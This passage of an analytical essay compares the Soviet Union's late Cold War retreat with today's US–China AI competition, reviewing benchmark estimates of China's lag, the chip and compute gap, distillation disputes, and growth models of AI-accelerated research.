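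Gorbachev made his most radical changes only after this. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops without asking for anything in return. He decided against publishing the true cost of defence because it would have made the cuts look absurdly small. In 1989 he let the Communist governments of eastern Europe fall. Germany reunited inside NATO in 1990, the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had split into fifteen states.

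### Decline or new ideas

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic decline and isolation from global production explain most of this retreat. Many scholars had credited the "new thinking" of Gorbachev and his advisers, who rejected the old doctrine of unending struggle with the West. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore looked at the hard-liners, who did not share these ideas. If ideas were decisive, the hard-liners should have reacted differently to the same economic facts.

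Even Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said years later that the Soviet Union had lacked the power to oppose the NATO countries. Igor Belousov, who headed the commission on military industry, told colleagues during arms talks that the economy was nearly broken and that they could accept a two-to-one disadvantage. Hard-liners fought particular concessions, but Brooks and Wohlforth found no sign that they had an alternative overall policy.

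Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), replied that this account gave too little weight to the new thinkers. He agreed that the reforms would not have begun without economic decline, but argued that decline alone was not enough to produce them. In his view, most Soviet leaders would have carried on indefinitely without major reform, hard-liners did obstruct arms control, and Yazov may have gone along with Gorbachev for the sake of his career. English also thought the hard-liners had an alternative. He cited General Makhmut Gareev, Ogarkov's former deputy, who had wanted to drop costly clients in poor countries, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching the United States weapon for weapon.

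Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, answered that Gareev had also wanted smaller armed forces and a reduced presence in eastern Europe, so his alternative was itself a retreat. They added that they had called retreat the most likely response, not an inevitable one, and that English had not said how likely he thought the other responses were.

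Much of the evidence on both sides comes from memoirs and interviews, in which participants had reputations to protect. A 2001 review in *America* of English's book on the new thinkers, *Russia and the Idea of the West*, praised the book but criticised its reliance on memoirs. The hard-liners' testimony is somewhat more convincing because it went against their interests. They blamed Gorbachev for the collapse and had every reason to say that the Soviet Union could have carried on.

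An essay in The New York Review of Books raises a different difficulty, which is that communism was expanding in earlier postwar decades even though the West's advantage was greater then. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the trend mattered more than the level, since the Soviet Union was catching up in the 1950s and falling behind in the 1980s. Their theory explains well why military spending had to fall and why Gorbachev's opponents had so little to offer.

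Decline explains less well why Soviet troops stayed in their barracks in 1989. An army can disperse a crowd without microelectronics, as the Chinese army showed in Beijing that June, and North Korea's rulers have held on through far worse poverty. The Politburo had decided against invading Poland years earlier, so cost was clearly part of the reason. But a different leader might well have used force, at least for a time. Decline made some kind of retreat likely, while Gorbachev's choices strongly influenced how far it went and how peaceful it was.

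### What the arsenal protected

In 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, considerably more than the United States. It also had a secure second strike, the ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear damage on an attacker even after absorbing a full attack. When Soviet leaders gave up eastern Europe, they lost the buffer that Stalin had wanted after two German invasions, but they did not have to fear a third. Brooks and Wohlforth say the weapons provided a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier to accept, but they do not count the weapons as a cause of the retreat, because little about them had changed.

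Other scholars give nuclear weapons a larger role. The historian David Holloway points out that Gorbachev's new thinking started from the premise that nuclear weapons required a new approach to international politics. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok agrees that the danger of nuclear disaster was an important motive for disarmament but thinks Gorbachev's personality and plans for reform mattered at least as much.

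American nuclear weapons also restrained the Soviet Union. A declining great power has a motive for preventive war, as Japan did in 1941, and some Soviet officers expected their position to get much worse. But in Powell's model, no decline can justify a war that destroys half of what is at stake, and a nuclear war would probably have destroyed more than that.

The Soviet arsenal could deter foreign armies, but it could not hold the Soviet bloc together. Moscow was losing control through strikes, elections, unpaid debts and declarations of independence, and it could hardly threaten to bomb Warsaw or Vilnius to keep them loyal. The West's lead, which had developed at home, brought it new allies and markets without conquest or a hostile population to police, but only after the Soviet system had failed from within. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Western companies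 bought factories across the region. This account assumes that nobody can disarm a nuclear arsenal, an assumption that advanced AI might one day put in doubt.

### The 1991 analogy and China

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, used the Soviet collapse as a model in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build it quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", though he presented the strategy as a guess and expected it to be very difficult.

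The analogy fits best in chips. The United States and its allies control most of the technology for making advanced chips, and they restrict sales to China much as CoCom restricted sales to the Soviet Union. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has an interest in the controls, but the forecast gap resembles the Soviet lag in computers.

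In most other respects China is in a much stronger position:

| | Soviet Union in the 1980s | China in the mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | at most about half the American | larger than the American, measured by local purchasing power |
| Defence burden | 15–20% of output | perhaps 2% |
| Place in world production | largely isolated | the largest manufacturer |
| Subsidies to an empire | large and rising | none comparable |

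China can also retaliate against export controls by withholding goods that other countries need, such as refined rare earths, whereas the Soviet Union mostly sold oil, gas and raw materials. Censorship and police surveillance have not kept China from building a world-class computer industry. This counts against applying Van Evera's argument to governments that police their own people, and it supports Liberman's view that computers help the police more than they help dissidents. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the frontier in AI models.

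China's leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse. Xi Jinping reportedly told party officials in 2012 that the Soviet party fell because its convictions had wavered and nobody was man enough to resist. If English is right that leadership decided the Soviet response, a large Western lead in AI might make Xi more repressive and better armed rather than more willing to bargain. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, a lead could eventually wear down even hard-liners, but only by putting more strain on China than it could bear. In the Soviet case, that took more than a decade of worsening stagnation on top of an enormous military burden.

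Russia's territorial retreat in 1991 did not last. It kept a nuclear arsenal large enough to deter any invasion, rebuilt part of its army, and began seizing Ukrainian territory in 2014.

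## The gap between American and Chinese AI since 2023

China is far behind the United States in AI chips, as the Soviet Union was in computers, yet its best AI models have mostly been only four to nine months behind the best American ones. This lag was steady or shrinking until the summer of 2026, so the American lead in models was not obviously compounding. Some results since October suggest the lag may be growing again.

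### How far behind

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch finds that Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match American scores, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

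The lag shrinks when a follower releases a model, then grows until its next release. In July 2025, a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 145, slightly more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in March. Three prominent Chinese models released later that year also scored about 145, while the American record rose from about 147 to 154. China's lag therefore grew from four months in July to about nine at the end of December. Measuring the lag only when Qwen3 came out would have made China's position look much better than it was by December.

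The American government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen, on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI borrows a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

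*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds of solving any task by the same factor. CAISI scales its scores so that 200 points triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes the American model's odds about 13 times better. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

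DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months, mainly because the company reported different tests. On well-known mathematics and science exams, the two countries' models were nearly level. The gap was much wider on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models also lagged further on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

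Private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train on questions like the public ones or report only the tests that went well. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

The Stanford AI Index, an annual report, reported a much smaller gap. It used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed", with the American model 2.7% ahead, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

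The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but both models can answer most everyday questions well, so such votes do not show which model could finish a day's programming unaided.

Other percentage estimates of the gap have a similar problem. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. The trend is probably real, but percentage gaps also shrink when both countries' models get close to full marks, regardless of how they compare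 on harder tasks.

### Whether the lag is growing

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Estimates that China was six to 12 months behind had reassured American policymakers, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed.

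Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Even so, open-weight models had been catching up. Earlier that month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) had put their lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

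Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about three months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. The commentator She Zongming describes this period in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), asking in the title whether Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had saved face for China. Moonshot released the model on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

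Within six weeks the gap was 18 points, based on scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), an essay by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng on why American models are ahead again. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came twelfth with 47.

In the meantime, the Americans had released new models, and Artificial Analysis had replaced much of its index at the end of October, adding harder tasks in science and software engineering and more unpublished questions. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a gap of only 11 or 12 points. This may be the gap on the new index before the American releases in November. If so, the change of tests widened Kimi's gap with the top model more than the new models did, and the old index had understated the American lead, much as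 DeepSeek's choice of tests did in April.

Kimi K3.1 Pro still looks close to the frontier when the gap is measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi had reached an earlier frontier score 93 days after a closed model did. The delay was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model. These delays cover only levels the leader had already passed, so they cannot show how long anyone will take to match Fable 5.2.

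| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

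These estimates use different tests and different groups of models, so the order of the rows does not show a trend. Where one organisation has repeated its own measurement, as AISI did for hacking, the lag shrank up to July 2026. The evidence that it has since grown is the new Artificial Analysis ranking and the quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a similar quiet spell in late 2025 ended with China catching up again.

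### Turnover among companies

Any one company's lead has been much less secure than the American lead as a whole. According to data from Epoch AI, OpenAI set the ECI record in September 2024 with o1-mini, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, and raised it in December with o1. Google took the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 16 days later. OpenAI set a new record with GPT-5 in August, and Google beat it with Gemini 3 Pro in November.

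In 2026 Anthropic was usually ahead. Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index on 9 June with a four-point lead, and GPT-5.6 Sol cut that lead to one point about a month later. Claude Opus 5 was first in early August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on a revised version of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October, and Fable 5.2 led by three points in early December. Anthropic was first or tied at each of these dates over six months, though OpenAI may have led for a time in between. Anthropic needed five models to do this, and Fable 5 held first place for two months at most.

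The field also became more crowded. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. Two of the six, Moonshot and Z.ai, were Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than the best models from Meta and from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The lead also changes quickly among Chinese developers. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook it in April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was ahead on the Intelligence Index by June, and Kimi K3 passed them all in July. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. The failure of one Chinese company would therefore not set the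 country back far.

If a lead in AI compounded strongly inside a company, one company should have pulled away from the others by now. None had done so by the end of 2025. Anthropic has come closest in 2026, but it leads by only three points on an index, and two American rivals are right behind. The United States has stayed in front partly because it has several companies that can take over when the leader slips.

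### How leads leak

Some of the leader's knowledge reaches its rivals through published research. A paper that explains a new training method lets others skip the failed experiments that came before it. The leader also learns from its rivals. Qi notes that DeepSeek showed the industry in 2025 how cheaply a strong model could run, and that American companies have since adopted Chinese ideas about efficiency. By late 2026, some OpenAI and Google models competed with Chinese ones on cost as well as ability.

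Publishing a model's weights reveals more than publishing a paper about it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, study it or train it further. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American company can build on it without asking permission. American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so the advances behind any Chinese lead reach rivals faster than those behind an American one.

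The most disputed route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Qi thinks the most valuable outputs are complete records of a model working through a long task, such as reading a large program, finding a bug, testing a fix and trying again when it fails. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger operation in September. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores.

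The Chinese companies have not confirmed the details. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own architecture. She Zongming argues that Chinese models do not depend on distillation, because Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had tightened their defences. This is only partial evidence, since Moonshot could have collected its data earlier. The accusers also have a commercial interest. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the catching up came from distillation.

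If distillation does matter a great deal, it helps explain why the lag has been so steady. Chinese developers could use the outputs of each stronger American model to train a better model of their own, so American progress would also drive Chinese progress. A developer that relied on distillation in this way would have trouble overtaking the American models, and it would be badly set back if it lost access to them.

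Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. They know which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish that information. Theft could transfer a whole model at once, though only a thief with enough chips could make much use of it. Both routes are much harder to measure than published papers or weights.

Leads also shrink because costs fall. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, which was then five weeks old. Training also gets cheaper as developers find better methods, so the first company to reach a new level of capability pays the most for it, and a follower can get there later with fewer chips.

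### What hides or preserves a lead

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, and a company may keep a stronger one in its laboratory for months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. DeepSeek's R1 came out in between, and alarmed American investors because it was only three ECI points behind o1, OpenAI's best released model, though it was nearly eight points behind o3. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so it is hard to know whether the rankings overstate or understate the gap at any given time. This problem will matter more if companies start to keep their best models for their own research.

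Secrecy slows the spread of methods. Epoch AI can confidently estimate how much computation DeepSeek used to train its models because DeepSeek publishes the necessary details, but Epoch lists the figure as unknown for most models that Anthropic and Google released in 2025. American companies have also begun to block distillation more actively. Qi reports that Anthropic has introduced technical measures to stop outsiders from collecting Claude's reasoning on a large scale, and that OpenAI has published its first report on the problem. In Qi's view, American companies are reducing the flow of knowledge to their rivals just as they make more use of their own models in research.

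Developers with more computing power can keep a lead even when everyone knows the method. Companies now train models to carry out long tasks by having them repeatedly attempt the same kind of task in simulated working environments and rewarding success. Every attempt takes computing power, so a developer that used clever design to reduce the amount needed for the first stage of training may still not have enough for this later stage.

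### The gap in compute

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its chips are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, and cost $6.4 billion to install. Epoch based the estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and what is known about the chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts the site at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

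A single site could be unrepresentative, but chip production shows a similar gap. Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. This implies that Nvidia's output of computing power is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Nvidia's output would then still be about 100 times Huawei's.

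In the forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output in 2026 is a larger percentage of Nvidia's than in the other forecast, but that percentage halves within a year. The two forecasts differ on whether Huawei is gaining or losing ground, though both show it far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

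Chinese developers can use more computing power than Huawei's chips provide, because they also have Nvidia chips, including some they rent in other countries. American export controls limit this supply, so the total depends heavily on policy. CFR, which favours keeping the controls, estimates that if the United States allowed the sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, they would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

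Chinese chips are better established for running AI models than for training them. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a fast, cheap version of its model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training as long as they can get them.

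That preference may be weakening. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have begun to power some training runs. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If Chinese companies can train frontier models on domestic chips, export controls will constrain them less, but they will still have far fewer chips than American companies.

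### Why so few chips have gone so far

With a compute gap this large, a lag of only a few months is surprising. Epoch's estimates of the arithmetic operations used to train each model help to explain it:

| Model | Company | Announced | Operations (10²⁴) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
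| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4 | 145 |

DeepSeek matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the computation, and Moonshot came within two or three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth. Among models of similar age, differences in method mattered more than differences in computation. The computation figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative, but this conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of several. Kimi K2 Thinking scored six points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with almost the same amount of computation, which shows how much methods improved in ten months.

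The table counts only the computation that went into the finished model. It omits experiments, abandoned attempts and any computation a rival used to generate outputs that the follower trained on. The leader needs more experiments than the follower because it does not yet know what works. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. A Chinese company that publishes its weights leaves some of the work of running the model to those who download it, and can keep more of its own chips for training.

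None of these advantages is permanent. If the best methods require enormous numbers of trial runs, a follower will need more chips even to copy them, and if American companies stop publishing and block distillation, the follower will have to pay for more of its own experiments. A November headline in Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, problems with chips and the campaign against distillation. A nine-month lag would return the gap to its late-2025 level, well within the range since 2023.

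Longer intervals between Chinese flagship models would be an early sign that chips had become the limit. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November 2026 but may not appear until 2027, and the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. A lag that grew over several successive Chinese flagships on the same private tests would be stronger evidence. The evidence would be especially strong if the gap grew fastest on long programming and science tasks, where training takes the most computing power, and if Chinese companies with more chips pulled ahead of those with fewer. Nobody yet has a long enough series of such tests. The Artificial Analysis results fit this account, but they come from one change of index and one round of American releases.

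### A steady lag can hide a growing lead

When progress speeds up, the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A seven-month lag amounts to three and a half points at the slower rate and about eight at the faster one.

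Something like this may have happened in 2026. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January, or eight points. An earlier lag of seven months, at 14 points a year, was also eight points. The followers would have cut their delay by almost half without getting any closer in ability. The comparison is rough, since the seven-month lag is between countries and the four-month lag is between open and closed models, and the frontier moves in jumps. But it illustrates how the lag can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same.

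In CAISI's model, a lead that stays the same in points means that the ratio between the two sides' odds of solving a task also stays the same. But a seven-month lag may soon amount to more points than it used to. Qi cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. If Chinese companies stayed seven months behind a frontier moving at that speed, the gap would equal more than 13 months of progress at the earlier pace.

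## AI that speeds up AI research

Using AI in AI research is the most likely source of a compounding lead, because each system can help build the next. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists such compounding as one reason the United States might acquire powerful AI well before other countries.

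### How the loop works

To develop a frontier model, a company has to write a lot of software, think of ways to improve training, test them in small experiments and then run the full training for weeks or months. Models now write much of the software. METR researcher Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that by March 2026 public models had an even chance of completing easily checked programming tasks that would take a person at least a month. The tasks they could complete reliably were much shorter.

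Models also run experiments and propose methods. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which models suggest changes to a program, test each one and build on those that work. It sped up one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. The gain was small, but a better model can find the next improvement sooner, so improvements can build on each other.

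People still direct most of this work. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic does not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is close to replacing all its research staff. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. A company can gain an advantage long before full automation. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before that point.

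### The growth equation

Economists describe loops of this kind with an equation in which the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*φ*

Here *A* is capability, *t* is time, and *k* is everything else that affects progress, such as the number of chips. The exponent *φ* measures how much existing capability helps further progress. If *φ* is 0, existing capability does not help, and capability rises in a straight line. If *φ* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, which produces exponential growth. If *φ* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

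Now suppose a leader with capability *A* and a follower with a lower capability *B* both obey this equation. The leader's percentage growth rate is *kA*^(*φ*−1) and the follower's is *kB*^(*φ*−1), so the ratio between them grows at the rate

*k*(*A*^(*φ*−1) − *B*^(*φ*−1))

This is negative if *φ* is below 1, so the follower gradually catches up in relative terms. It is zero if *φ* is exactly 1 and positive if *φ* is above 1, in which case the lead compounds.

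The case *φ* = 2 is easy to work out, because the solution is *A* = 1/(*k*(*t*\* − *t*)), where *t*\* is the date at which the formula gives an infinite value. Let that date be month 24 for the leader. A follower that is always six months behind reaches it in month 30, so the ratio between them is (30 − *t*)/(24 − *t*). The first three rows of the table all start with a six-month lag and a ratio of 1.25:

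| Exponent | Start | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *φ* = ½ | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| *φ* = 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| *φ* = 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| *φ* = 2, follower copies 10% of the gap each month | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.42 |

By month 23 of the third case, the leader has 24 times its original capability and the follower has less than 3.5 times the leader's original level, although the lag between them has not changed. The equation eventually gives an infinite value, which hardly anyone expects capability to reach. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats that value as a sign that some limit must take over before then. But the equation could describe the preceding months well, and the ratio between leader and follower changes most in those months.

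These ratios depend on the scale, as do percentage gaps between benchmark scores. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress looks linear in points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The equation works best when *A* is something countable, such as how much research a model can do with a given number of chips.

### How copying can cancel the effect

The last row of the table adds diffusion. Besides doing its own research, the follower closes a fraction *d* of the gap each month by copying, so that its capability grows according to

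d*B*/d*t* = *kB*² + *d*(*A* − *B*)

With this addition, the ratio shrinks as long as *d* is larger than *kB*, the rate at which the follower would grow on its own. At the start, the follower's own research adds only 3.3% a month, so copying 10% of the gap each month lets it catch up a little. Its own growth rate passes 10% in about month 15, and the ratio rises from then on. In month 23 the ratio is still only 1.42, compared with 7 without copying.

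Copying at a constant speed therefore delays the divergence for a long time but does not prevent it. Copying would have to accelerate along with research to prevent it completely. To hold the ratio at 1.25, a follower would have to cut its lag from six months to six weeks by month 18 and to about a week by month 23.

Some kinds of copying might speed up that much. A follower that can rent the leader's best model immediately gains part of the leader's research capacity, and AI could help it reproduce a method from a brief description. But people change jobs no faster than before, and rivals cannot rent or distil a model that the leader keeps for its own research. Theft remains possible, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts think espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived.

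### Returns to research effort

Ord derives the exponent from a standard model of economic growth by the American economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* its productivity. The exponent *λ*, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and *β* allows for discoveries becoming harder as people make the easy ones first. Human labour grows slowly, so *β* holds progress back. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the models, *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

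*φ* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

The lead therefore compounds if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if better models add labour faster than the problems get harder. If *λ* is 0.6, the exponent is 1.1 when *β* is 0.5 and 0.8 when *β* is 0.8.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning in 2025 for Forethought, a research organisation, and asked whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion while the number of chips stayed fixed. Forethought expresses the returns as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which in Jones's model is *λ*/*β*. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes, with a middle value of 1.2, slightly above the threshold. Such estimates rely largely on data from older fields,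 such as computer vision, in which people did the research.

Better data might not settle the question. Ord shows that small differences near the threshold lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Returns could also be high for several years and then fall, so a few years of acceleration can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

### Chips, time and harder problems

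An AI company with unlimited programmers would still have to test its ideas, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Training a new generation of models also takes months. Forethought considers these the two main obstacles and expects both to slow progress. But it notes that developers have been making experiments and training runs more efficient for years, and thinks this might let progress keep accelerating on the same chips.

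Ord puts more weight on the generation time, his term for how long one trip around the loop takes. In an example from the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers that design faster computers need two years for the first doubling of speed, one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only because each round is shorter than the last. If a round always takes at least, say, a week, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, designing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines would take decades. Ord doubts that anyone can bring all of these times close to zero.

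He thinks it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research, continue for a while at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off as models approach some limit. This matters for a rival even though capability stays finite. Suppose capability doubles once a year when people do the research and ten times a year when AI does it. A leader six months ahead would be 1.4 times as capable as the follower before the change, and 32 times as capable once AI does the research on both sides. The ratio would stay at 32 until the leader neared the limit, after which the follower would catch up.

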